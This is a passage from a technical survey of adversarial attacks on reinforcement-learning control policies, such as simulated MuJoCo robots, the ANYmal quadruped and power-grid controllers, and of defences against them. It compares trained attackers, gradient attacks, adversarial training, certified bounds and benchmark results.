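Russo and Proutiere compared their attacker with a gradient attack on four small control tasks: two versions of MountainCar, balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They trained three victims per task with DQN or DDPG, but trained the attacker against only one of the three. The table gives the loss in discounted return at ε = 0.05.

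| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Trained attacker, on the victim it trained against | Trained attacker, average over three victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| CartPole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| LunarLander | DDPG | gain of 0.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% |

The trained attacker did more damage in every task, even when averaged across victims, most of which it had not trained against. Russo and Proutiere conclude that their attacks generalise well across victims. The results for CartPole and continuous MountainCar support this, but those for discrete MountainCar do not. There, if the three victims are weighted equally, the two that the attacker had not trained against lost only about 18 per cent on average, little more than under the gradient attack.

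The gradient attack was a weakened version of the lowest-value attack by Pattanaik and colleagues. To save time, Russo and Proutiere always took a step of the full length ε, which removes the check on Q-values that seems to have given the original much of its strength. The comparison therefore exaggerates the trained attacker's advantage over a careful gradient attack. It is still one of the closest comparisons to a direct test against FGSM, because the baseline, like FGSM, computes one gradient and takes one step.

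The gradient attack had almost no effect on the DDPG victims, possibly because the critic's slope is close to zero at a trained policy's own action, as with FGM_QAC. The budget may also have been too small for LunarLander, where the researchers left some inputs unnormalised.

In Pong, the attacker received four numbers, the two coordinates of the ball and the vertical positions of the two bats, which avoided the huge space of possible images. At each step, it could move the ball or one of the bats by one pixel in the image that the victim saw. With so few options, the attacker could be trained with DQN. The victim began with the maximum score, and after 500 training episodes the attacker had brought the score close to the minimum.

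This attack still works after rounding and alters only one frame per step, so it avoids two objections to the 2017 Atari results. But someone has to decide in advance which objects matter and write a program to find them, which is easier in Pong than in most games. Russo and Proutiere also point out that the two attacks change the image so differently that their scores are not directly comparable.

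### Smooth policies limit the damage

The same paper gives an upper limit on the damage from any attack, similar to Zhang and colleagues' bound. Let α be the distance between action probabilities, written D in that bound, and R the largest reward, written R_max there. Let M be the largest absolute state value without an attack, and g the largest loss of value that the attack causes.

A change of α in the action probabilities can alter the expected immediate reward by at most 2αR. It can alter the expected value of the next state by at most 2αM, which counts for γ times as much. The loss that remains from the next state onwards is at most γg. Therefore

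g ≤ 2αR + 2γαM + γg,

and solving for g gives

g ≤ 2α(R + γM)/(1 − γ).

M can be no larger than R/(1 − γ). Russo and Proutiere (2021) substitute this limit in their slides for the conference version, *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, which simplifies the bound to 2αR/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000αR, almost the same as the bound by Zhang and colleagues. The longer form gives a tighter bound if the victim's values are small, for instance 2,180αR when M = 10R.

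If the action probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance between readings, then α is at most Lε, and the bound grows in proportion to the budget. Russo and Proutiere use this to explain why policies trained with DDPG resisted attack better than those trained with DQN. At ε = 0.07, their attacker lowered the return by 30 per cent on discrete MountainCar but 13 per cent on the continuous version.

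The bound does not strictly support that explanation. A DDPG policy outputs a single action for each reading, so its action distributions at two readings are identical if the actions match and do not overlap at all if they differ. Almost any false reading shifts the action a little, which makes α equal to 1 however smooth the policy is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to the action. For small shifts, α then grows in proportion to the shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The two versions of MountainCar also have different rewards, so equal percentage losses would not mean equal robustness.

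### The SA-RL training loop

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained attackers for the MuJoCo robots. They call the result the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attacker; later papers call it SA-RL. Training works as follows:

1. Create an attacker network that takes the true state and outputs a bell curve over perturbations, with one number per input.
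2. Read the true state s and draw a perturbation Δ from the bell curve.
3. Add Δ to s and clip the result so that no input has moved by more than ε.
4. Feed the altered reading to the victim and pass its action to the simulator, which returns the reward r and the next true state s′.
5. Store s, Δ, −r and s′.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there is a full batch, then use PPO to make perturbations that led to higher returns for the attacker more likely.
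7. Collect a new batch with the updated attacker, and continue for a set number of rounds.

The victim's weights stay fixed, and no step uses its gradients. The attacker stores the unclipped Δ, so the clipping also becomes part of the environment.

In 2019 Russo and Proutiere ruled out algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution, such as TRPO, arguing that an attacker could not maintain a probability for every possible reading. A normal distribution avoids this problem because it needs only a mean and a variance for each input. Their 2021 slides list both PPO and DDPG as suitable methods.

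A hopper that stays up earns roughly 3 points per step, so the attacker's reward is about −3 per step. If a perturbation makes the hopper fall after 200 steps, the attacker avoids up to 800 more of these losses. An attacker trained with PPO can therefore learn to set up a fall over several steps, even if the first perturbations don't immediately reduce the hopper's reward.

Once trained, the attacker takes little computation to run. It is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that produces each perturbation in a single forward pass, whereas PGD computes gradients repeatedly.

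### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on one PPO policy per robot, with 50 episodes per attack and the ℓ∞ budgets given earlier. The critic attack follows the gradient of PPO's own value estimate. For the imitator attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues proposed in 2019, Zhang's team trained a copy of the victim on 100 episodes of its behaviour, ran MAD on the copy and fed the resulting perturbations to the real victim.

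| Robot | No attack | Critic | MAD | Imitator | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

On all four robots, the victims scored lower under SA-RL than under any other attack, including random noise. All the attacks had the same budget, so the differences come from how well each one used it.

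On the Ant and the HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop moving forward, which left them with a small positive score. SA-RL made them run backwards, and the scores became negative because these tasks reward forward speed. SA-RL can find a steady backward run because its reward rises with every step the robot takes backwards, whereas an attack that changes the torques as much as possible does not optimise for this.

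SA-RL's advantage over Robust Sarsa is more than 1,100 points on these two robots, well beyond what chance could explain over 50 episodes. On the hopper it is only 158 points, but this is also unlikely to be chance, since the score under SA-RL had a standard deviation of only 9. On Walker2d the gap of 250 points is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference, especially since both scores are the lowest of many attempts.

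### Limits of the comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics with different settings for Robust Sarsa and between 100 and 200 attackers per victim for SA-RL, and in each case reported the lowest score. This search is reasonable if the aim is to find a victim's worst case, since an attacker with time can also try many settings. But it makes the table a poor guide to what a single training run would achieve. SA-RL also had several times as many attempts as Robust Sarsa, and MAD had no comparable search.

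The experiment didn't measure plain one-step FGSM, so no column shows it. FGSM would probably have done less damage than MAD and Robust Sarsa, which take many gradient steps, just as it did less damage than PGD on Aliengo and ANYmal.

The search also required many interactions with the victim. Zhang and colleagues trained the victims for 2 million steps on three of the robots and 10 million on the Ant. If each of 100 attackers on the hopper also needed 2 million steps, the search would take 200 million steps. At 0.008 seconds per step, that is more than 18 days of continuous hopping, not counting the time to pick up the robot after every fall. This is feasible in a simulator, but an outsider with a single real machine would find the imitator attack more practical because it needs only 100 recorded episodes. However, that attack left the Ant with 3,668 points.

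The attackers were also not always the strongest available. The paper reports results for both SA-RL and Robust Sarsa against 28 victims, one for each of seven training methods on four robots. Robust Sarsa did more damage to five of them. For example, it lowered the score of a Walker2d policy with memory to 1,259, while SA-RL lowered it to 1,523. No attack can do more damage than the optimal one, so PPO had not found the optimal attack in these five cases, even after a search over 100 or more attackers.

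Four of the five victims had trained in alternation with an attacker, and four had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. A recurrent victim may respond differently to the same reading at different times, so the robot's current state is not enough to predict the victim's action. In these cases Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker a recurrent network, but it still had to infer what information the victim's network carried. A trained attacker can still reach the worst case in principle, but a score under SA-RL is only evidence that the worst case is at least that bad.

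### When an optimal attack is easy to compute

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked out when an attacker can compute the optimal attack efficiently. The attacker may alter the true state, the observation, the action, the reward or any combination of these. They divide each step into four stages, one for each kind of change. The attacker remembers what has happened within the current step and forgets it when the next begins. Each stage uses a discount of γ^(1/4), which keeps the total discount per step at γ.

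If there are finitely many states, observations, actions and possible rewards, an attacker can compute the optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. An attacker who does not know the victim or the environment can learn the optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples.

A similar result holds for some problems with infinitely many states. Both the environment and the victim must be linear, meaning that their probabilities are products of known features and fixed weights. Neural networks are not generally linear in this sense. The single-stage construction by Zhang and colleagues multiplies the victim's probabilities by the environment's, which gives a quadratic expression. Separating the stages keeps each one linear, so standard methods for linear problems apply.

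The method extends to victims with memory by adding the memory's contents to the attacker's state, which can require a lot of computation. For example, on a grid of 100 squares, a victim that remembers its last three readings can have a million different histories.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the attacks on a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. The victim has 20 moves to reach the opposite corner, earns 1 point for each move that ends there and loses 20 points whenever it enters lava. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker can interfere only in two regions near the other corners. The best attack on observations lowered the score to −100 by tricking the victim into entering lava, and the best attack on actions lowered it to −160. Changing the victim's true position lowered the score only to 0.

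Finding the best defence is much harder than finding the best attack. McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They consider an attacker who is allowed only one false reading for each state. The victim then faces an ordinary problem with imperfect sensors, and finding the best policy that uses no memory is already NP-hard for such problems. If the attacker cannot alter observations, the difficulty disappears for finite problems with a fixed number of steps. In the lava example, the victim knew which regions were unsafe and could still score 3 by walking between them.

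For robots and video games, a polynomial in the number of states can still be very large. Dividing each of the hopper's 11 readings into just ten levels gives 100 billion states. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that directly trained attackers can in principle be optimal but may become intractable when the state space is large. An attacker like SA-RL has to choose 11 numbers at every step on the hopper, and would have to choose 28,224 on an Atari game with four stacked frames.

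## What training against noise, gradients and trained attackers achieves

One way to judge an attack is to train a policy against it and then try other attacks on that policy. If the policy withstands only the attack used in training, that attack was a poor guide to the policy's weaknesses. Researchers have done this with noise, gradient attacks and two trained attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD. In PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2021, a trained network chooses how to change the victim's action and a gradient method finds the perturbation. Most of the results come from the simulated robots and budgets listed earlier.

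### Noise

Training with noise means adding random changes to the readings while the policy learns. Suppose that a linear output wᵀx misses its target by e. Under uniform noise of size ε, the average squared error is

e² + (ε²/3)‖w‖₂²,

while under the worst perturbation of the same size it is

(|e| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Both favour smaller weights, but noise does so much more weakly. When e is zero, the second expression is R² times the first, where R is the ratio of FGSM's effect to that of noise. If the weights follow a bell curve, R² is roughly 21 on the hopper and 54,000 on a four-frame Atari input. Noise would have to be R times as large to have the same effect, and noise of that size could hide the information the policy needs. Kos and Song did find that a Pong policy retrained with noise resisted FGSM better, but they did not test slower, stronger attacks.

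Noise is also a poor test of robustness. The undefended Ant lost only 7 per cent of its score to noise, yet SA-RL made it run backwards. Policies that withstand strong attacks usually withstand noise too. The four policies that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD kept at least 96 per cent of their normal scores under noise.

### Gradient attacks

Pattanaik and colleagues trained policies on readings altered along a critic's gradient, mainly to help the policies cope with changes in the simulator's physics. Zhang and colleagues retested the method in 2021. Each row of the table describes the policy with median robustness among 21 training runs. The last column gives the undefended policy's score under SA-RL.

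| Robot | No attack | Critic attack | Noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | SA-RL, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,755 | 2,681 | 2,265 | 1,395 | 1,219 | 291 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,058 | 4,058 | 2,840 | 2,927 | 1,713 | 733 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 3,469 | 3,469 | 2,346 | 1,427 | 1,289 | −672 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,241 | 5,440 | 2,910 | 1,773 | 1,602 | 447 | −660 |

The critic attack no longer hurt these policies, but this protection did not extend to random noise. Noise cut the HalfCheetah's score by 44 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the undefended policy. Under SA-RL, the hopper and Walker2d scored lower than their undefended counterparts. The difference is clear for the hopper, whose scores barely varied between episodes, and less certain for Walker2d.

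For Walker2d and the Ant, the paper gives identical averages and standard deviations with and without the critic attack. Either the attack changed nothing or someone copied the wrong figures. The results for the other two robots support the same conclusion without these figures.

The gradient of PPO's critic is a poor indicator of which actions are harmful, so training on perturbations computed from it may make a policy robust to changes that were never very dangerous.

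### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO, which Zhang's group introduced in 2020, leaves the readings unaltered during training. It adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

κ Σ max D(π(s), π(ŝ)).

Here D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, the maximum is taken over all permitted false readings ŝ, and κ is the weight of the penalty. MAD solves the same maximisation problem, so SA-PPO penalises the changes in action that MAD searches for. The training program can search for the maximum with gradient steps or, as in the 2021 tests, calculate an upper limit on it.

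This protection extended to other attacks, unlike the protection from critic-based training. The HalfCheetah scored 3,632 normally, 3,624 under MAD and 3,028 under SA-RL. The hopper gained less. It still lost 27 per cent of its score to noise, and its score fell to 1,076 under SA-RL.

No setting of κ made the hopper as robust as the best policies trained with an attacker, and at κ = 1 its normal score was only 1,436. A policy has to react to its readings to keep the hopper balanced, which limits how smooth the policy can be. SA-PPO also gives the policy no practice in recovering from the wrong actions that false readings cause.

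### Training in alternation with an attacker

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper, gives the policy that practice:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, run the policy on the altered readings and update the policy with PPO.
2. Hold the policy fixed, run the attacker against it and update the attacker with PPO. This is one round of SA-RL training.
3. Repeat with the updated pair.

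The policy and its value estimates must both be trained on the altered readings, because using the true states made the results worse. Training took 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for the undefended policies.

Memory helps because a single altered reading may come from several true states. Against a fixed attacker, the policy faces a partially observable problem, and the best policy for such a problem usually depends on past readings and actions. Suppose a joint stays at an angle of 1.20 for two steps and the attacker may shift each reading by up to 0.05. A reading of 1.15 means the true angle is between 1.10 and 1.20. If the next reading is 1.25, the angle is between 1.20 and 1.30. The only angle in both ranges is 1.20, but a policy that sees only the latest reading cannot work this out. The attacker can prevent this by repeating the same false reading,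 but this limits its choices.

Zhang and colleagues gave some policies memory by using an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. Each table cell gives the normal score, then the lowest score across six attacks, including SA-RL.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
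| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

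Memory alone helped little, but ATLA worked better with memory on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues write that plain ATLA beat SA-PPO on the hopper and Walker2d, but in their own results SA-PPO did better on both. On the Ant, most of the protection came from the smoothness penalty. An attacker for this robot must learn to choose 111 numbers at every step, so plain ATLA may have trained the policy against a weak opponent.

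### What happened when a stronger attack came

Sun and colleagues then tried PA-AD on the SA-PPO policies and on the ATLA policies with memory and the smoothness penalty. They also trained new policies by alternating between training the policy and training a PA-AD attacker, a method they call PA-ATLA. The budgets stayed the same.

| Robot | SA-PPO: SA-RL / PA-AD | ATLA: SA-RL / PA-AD | PA-ATLA: SA-RL / PA-AD |
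|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

On the Ant, the SA-PPO policy scored 2,511 under the SA-RL attack but −1,296 under PA-AD, and the ATLA policy scored 3,765 under SA-RL but 220 under PA-AD. The scores under SA-RL were higher partly because SA-RL had difficulty finding effective perturbations of the Ant's 111 inputs. PA-AD's trained network only has to choose a target for the Ant's eight torques.

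Training against PA-AD (PA-ATLA) raised the scores under PA-AD on every robot, but the scores under SA-RL were slightly lower than ATLA's. The PA-ATLA hopper scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL, so withstanding the newer attack did not guarantee withstanding the older one. On all four robots, PA-ATLA's lowest score across all the attacks was still higher than ATLA's.

Sun and colleagues rank the policies by their average score across five attacks, including random noise. The average can hide a failure under a single attack. For example, the SA-PPO Ant averages 2,855 even though one attack makes it run backwards.

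Scores also depend on the training run. For *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues trained their own SA-PPO policies, and their Ant scored 2,355 under PA-AD. Their undefended hopper scored 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD, whereas Sun and colleagues' hopper had scored 636 under SA-RL and 160 under PA-AD. The stronger of the two attacks can therefore differ between policies for the same robot. PA-AD also needs the victim's weights, so its score is less relevant to an attacker who cannot get them.

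The lowest score under attack is an upper limit on a policy's worst case, and a better attack can always lower it.

### Certified bounds

A certificate, by contrast, proves that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. In the earlier example with four inputs, FGSM needs a budget of about 0.073 to change the action. Because the scores are linear, no other attack can do it with less, so the action is certified for any smaller budget.

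Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every unit in a neural network, one layer at a time. If each input lies within r of a centre c, a layer with weights W and offsets b produces outputs within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A rectified unit then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the chosen action's range of scores lies entirely above the range of every other action, no permitted reading can change the choice.

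These ranges can be too wide. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. If x lies between −ε and ε, each unit has a range from 0 to ε, so the calculated maximum of the sum is 2ε. The true maximum is ε, because the two units are never positive at the same time. Such errors build up through the layers, so the method may fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

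A certificate for an action does not always cover the return. With discrete actions, certifying every step of an undisturbed episode is enough, because each certified action leads to the same next state as before. If one step lacks a certificate, the proof has to follow every action the attacker could cause there. With continuous actions, the attacker can almost always shift the torques a little, so the proof must track a growing set of possible states. The general bound on lost value, based on the change in action probabilities, avoids this tracking but is too loose for ordinary networks.

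Training can also use these ranges as a penalty. RADIAL, one of the methods Li and colleagues retested, does this. Its lowest scores under six attacks were 993 on the hopper, 426 on Walker2d, 1,327 on the HalfCheetah and 2,364 on the Ant. SA-PPO did better on the first three and about as well on the Ant. Training with certified bounds therefore does not ensure a high score under attack, and these scores are not certified minimums.

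In randomised smoothing, the policy chooses its action by a vote over many noisy copies of the reading. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the underlying result for classifiers in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning action has a share p of the votes, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) in ℓ2 length can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p must exceed one half. At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is about 0.023. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates p from a limited number of votes.

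### The price in normal performance

Without any disturbance, the undefended HalfCheetah policy scored 7,117 and the SA-PPO policy scored 3,632, which is 49 per cent lower. ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty lowered the score by only 13 per cent, to 6,157. Even under random noise, the undefended policy scored 5,486, well above the SA-PPO policy's undisturbed score. A defence does not always lower the undisturbed score, however, as the SA-PPO hopper scored higher than the undefended one.

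Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an attacker interferes in a share q of HalfCheetah episodes and lowers each policy to its worst score in the 2021 tests. The average scores are then

- undefended: 7,117 − 7,777q
- SA-PPO: 3,632 − 604q
- ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty: 6,157 − 1,351q

SA-PPO has a better average result than an undefended policy only if attacks affect more than 49 per cent of episodes. For ATLA, the threshold is 15 per cent. If a machine can injure someone, avoiding the worst episodes may matter more than the average result.

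Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off between normal performance and robustness often comes from training and can be avoided. They consider perturbations that never change which action is best. A policy that takes the best action in every state then loses nothing under attack, so the best normal policy is also the most robust. The three-state example from the first section does not meet this condition, because the attacker makes the policy confuse states with different best actions. Robots rarely meet it exactly either, since the best torque usually changes at least slightly with the state.

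Training may also fail to find such a policy even when one exists. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small change helps. The strongest attacker lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those between a poor robust policy and a better one, so training can get stuck at the poor one. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

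Li and colleagues therefore train against a weaker attacker, which maximises how much the action probabilities change instead of the loss of return. Their full method, BAR-PPO, also includes some ordinary training on true readings. Each cell again gives the normal score and the lowest score under six attacks, this time including PA-AD.

| Robot | Undefended | Trained against the strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
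|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered the normal score by between 32 and 72 per cent. Training against the weaker attacker produced better policies both with and without an attack, so the best attack for testing a policy may not be the best one for training it. BAR-PPO lowers the normal score on the HalfCheetah by only 4 per cent, but the undefended policy in this comparison was much weaker than the one that scored 7,117 in 2021. The main comparison also leaves out PA-ATLA, whose published worst scores are higher on three of the four robots, although those scores come from different training runs and attackers.

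### Keeping the task learnable

An attack can be so strong that the policy cannot learn the task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. Under strong attacks near the bridge, the policy learns to avoid it if there is another route, but the task becomes impossible if the bridge is the only one. The paper's method limits the attack in each state to preserve a share α of the return that a full-strength attack would take away.

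The choice of α determines how much risk the policy learns to accept. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 points normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 normally and 7 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6 and the strongest attack allowed, the bridge is worth 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 and the detour 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6, so the policy learns to take the detour. With α = 0.8, the bridge is worth 8.4 and the detour 7.8, so it learns to cross the bridge.

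In tests on the HalfCheetah, policies trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust only near that size and did poorly against much larger or much smaller perturbations. Training with random sizes protected policies against a wider range. The reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 did better than random sizes at every strength tested and also scored higher without an attack. These experiments covered only observation attacks on one robot, with three training runs per setting. They used gradient attacks for both training and testing, so they do not show whether the policies would withstand SA-RL or PA-AD.

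Attackers can also learn too fast. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this problem for attackers that push on a machine instead of altering its readings. An attacker that learns faster than the controller can apply such large forces that the controller never learns to cope. Lee and Lee therefore reward the attacker for the ratio

total cost to the controller / total squared force.

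Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The ratio as written also rewards an attacker for doing almost nothing, because a pendulum incurs some cost even when it isn't pushed. The training program adds 1 to each denominator in its updates, which weakens this incentive when the forces are small.

Of the methods compared on a double pendulum, this one had the lowest cost at every force level, including one outside the training range, and in eight of nine tests with changed masses. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, where the episode does not end early. Observation attacks already have a fixed limit on perturbation size, so attackers cannot gain by exceeding it, but they can still learn faster than the policy.

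### A shared benchmark

Defences are hard to compare across papers because training runs, budgets and attacks differ. *RoAd-RL* provides common code and a benchmark of 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence. It covers DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic policies on a lunar lander and a motorway-driving task, with budgets up to 0.05. A score of 1 means the policy does as well across the budgets as it does normally.

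The defences in the benchmark alter the readings before they reach a trained policy, and some do more harm than the attacks. FGSM lowered the DQN lander's score to 0.793. Rounding the readings to four bits lowered it further, to 0.547, and a detector that replaced suspicious readings with earlier ones lowered it to −2.018. Averaging the last three readings raised the soft actor-critic lander's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but it lowered the soft actor-critic driving policy's score from 1.004 to 0.530, although PGD had not hurt that policy.

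Some high scores do not indicate robustness. The PPO driving policy scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence setting that the paper reports, which suggests that it takes the same actions whatever it observes. The PPO lander performed so poorly without attacks that attacks seemed to improve it.

The attacks have limits too. PGD takes ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget, so it uses the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. This may be why it did less damage than FGSM to the DQN lander. The attack code can also access the policy but not the defence, so it computes each perturbation as if there were no defence. An attacker who knew that the policy averaged three readings could hold the perturbation steady for three steps, and the average would then include the full perturbation.

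The benchmark does not yet include trained attackers or policies trained against attacks. Its developers plan to add adversarial training, black-box attacks and certified methods.

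## Tests on robots, power grids and vehicles, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have also attacked controllers for walking robots, power grids and vehicles, which have practical uses that Atari games and MuJoCo's simulated robots lack. Some of these controllers had learned to cope with random disturbances in training. Directed attacks still usually do more damage than random changes, but there are exceptions, and in some comparisons the attackers have unequal powers. Most of the tests ran in simulators, and two studies also used a physical robot.

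### Pushing a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The simpler one takes 48 numbers as input, including the body's orientation and speed and the positions of 12 joints. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the attacker pushed the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis. The attacker, a second network trained with PPO, received the same readings as the controller and could change the push at every control step.

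The researchers compared this attacker with four standard tests:

- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum force in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker made it fall every time. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

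The result provides little evidence about observation noise, because no test added random errors to the readings. The random pushes also stayed constant for seconds or came only once, while the attacker could time each push to the robot's posture.

Fast changes do not explain the whole gap. Shi's team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock the simulated robot over with joysticks. Each had five minutes, could push with up to 100 newtons and could override the commands for sideways movement and turning. The three who succeeded took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A trained attacker with the same controls took 1.38 seconds, even though it received no joint readings and could change its actions only five times per second. In another test, a trained attacker still knocked over a robot whose controller had been trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, but it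 had to push harder than against a controller without that training.

The attacker's goal also affected the result. When the researchers reversed the sign of the controller's reward, as SA-RL does, the attacker failed to make the robot fall. The controller loses points for tracking its command badly and for using too much torque, and a fall ends those losses, so this attacker gains more by making the robot walk badly than by knocking it over. On the hopper the incentive is the opposite, because every upright step earns points. The attacker that did make the robot fall lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and received extra reward when the body tilted or shook or a motor exceeded its torque limit.

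### False orientation readings on the real robot

ANYmal had used the second controller throughout a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The controller has more than 300 inputs, including 208 terrain heights, and a memory of earlier steps. Shi and colleagues let the attacker issue velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, add errors of up to 3 degrees to the orientation readings, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

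The researchers also penalised large weights in the attacker's network, which makes its output vary smoothly. Without the penalty, the output tended to jump between the two extremes, unlike real orientation errors.

In simulation, the attacker needed two channels to make the robot fall, and any two were enough. False orientation readings alone therefore failed at this budget. This was the closest match to the attacks on the hopper, but the attacker could alter only the orientation and had to leave the hundreds of other readings unchanged.

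In the hardware test, the researchers combined false orientation readings with malicious commands but applied no forces. On flat ground, the real robot lost its balance when the errors could reach 3 degrees and stayed up when they were limited to 2 degrees, as in the simulator. To protect the robot, the team stopped the runs before it hit the ground. They report no hardware success rate and no run with random errors of the same size. The test therefore confirms that the weakness exists outside the simulator, but it does not show that directed errors do more harm than noise on the real robot.

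Shi's team then trained the controller further, with the attacker present in 5 per cent of the simulated runs. New attackers could no longer make the robot fall, in simulation or in physical tests, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller's error in following speed commands changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains. It lost much less normal performance than the hardened HalfCheetah policies did, but these tests cover one controller and a few chosen kinds of interference.

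### Noise and estimated gradients on power grids

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compared noise with a gradient attack on two simulated tasks. In voltage regulation, the controller sets the output of generators and batteries to keep voltages and power flows within limits. In topology control, it switches lines and reconnects equipment to prevent overloads.

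The attacker had no access to the controller's weights, so it estimated the gradient from queries and used that estimate in an attack similar to MAD. In the voltage tests, the attacker's perturbation and the random noise had the same ℓ2 limit, 5 per cent of the scale of the normalised readings. The table gives average rewards over 200 test samples.

| Task | Controller | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack |
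|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 6 nodes | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| Voltage, 6 nodes | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| Voltage, 6 nodes | Model predictive control | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Voltage, 39 nodes | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Voltage, 39 nodes | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Voltage, 39 nodes | Model predictive control | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Topology | DQN variant | 202.4 | 168.8 | 42.1 |

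The gradient attack did more damage than noise in every row. On the small grid, noise worsened the PPO policy's score about half as much as the gradient attack did. For the other learned controllers, noise worsened the score about a fifth as much or less, and the PPO policy on the larger grid scored better with noise than without. Neither noise nor the gradient attack did much harm to model predictive control, which calculates its commands from an approximate physical model.

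The topology result is weaker evidence because the controller performed poorly even without interference, keeping the grid running for an average of only 18 steps. The average fell to 14 steps under noise and 5 under attack.

Random events do far more harm when they change the grid itself. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues let an attacker disconnect a power line every 50 steps, or about every four hours of simulated time, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. They tested the attacks on ten scenarios, against controllers that included the winners of two grid-control competitions.

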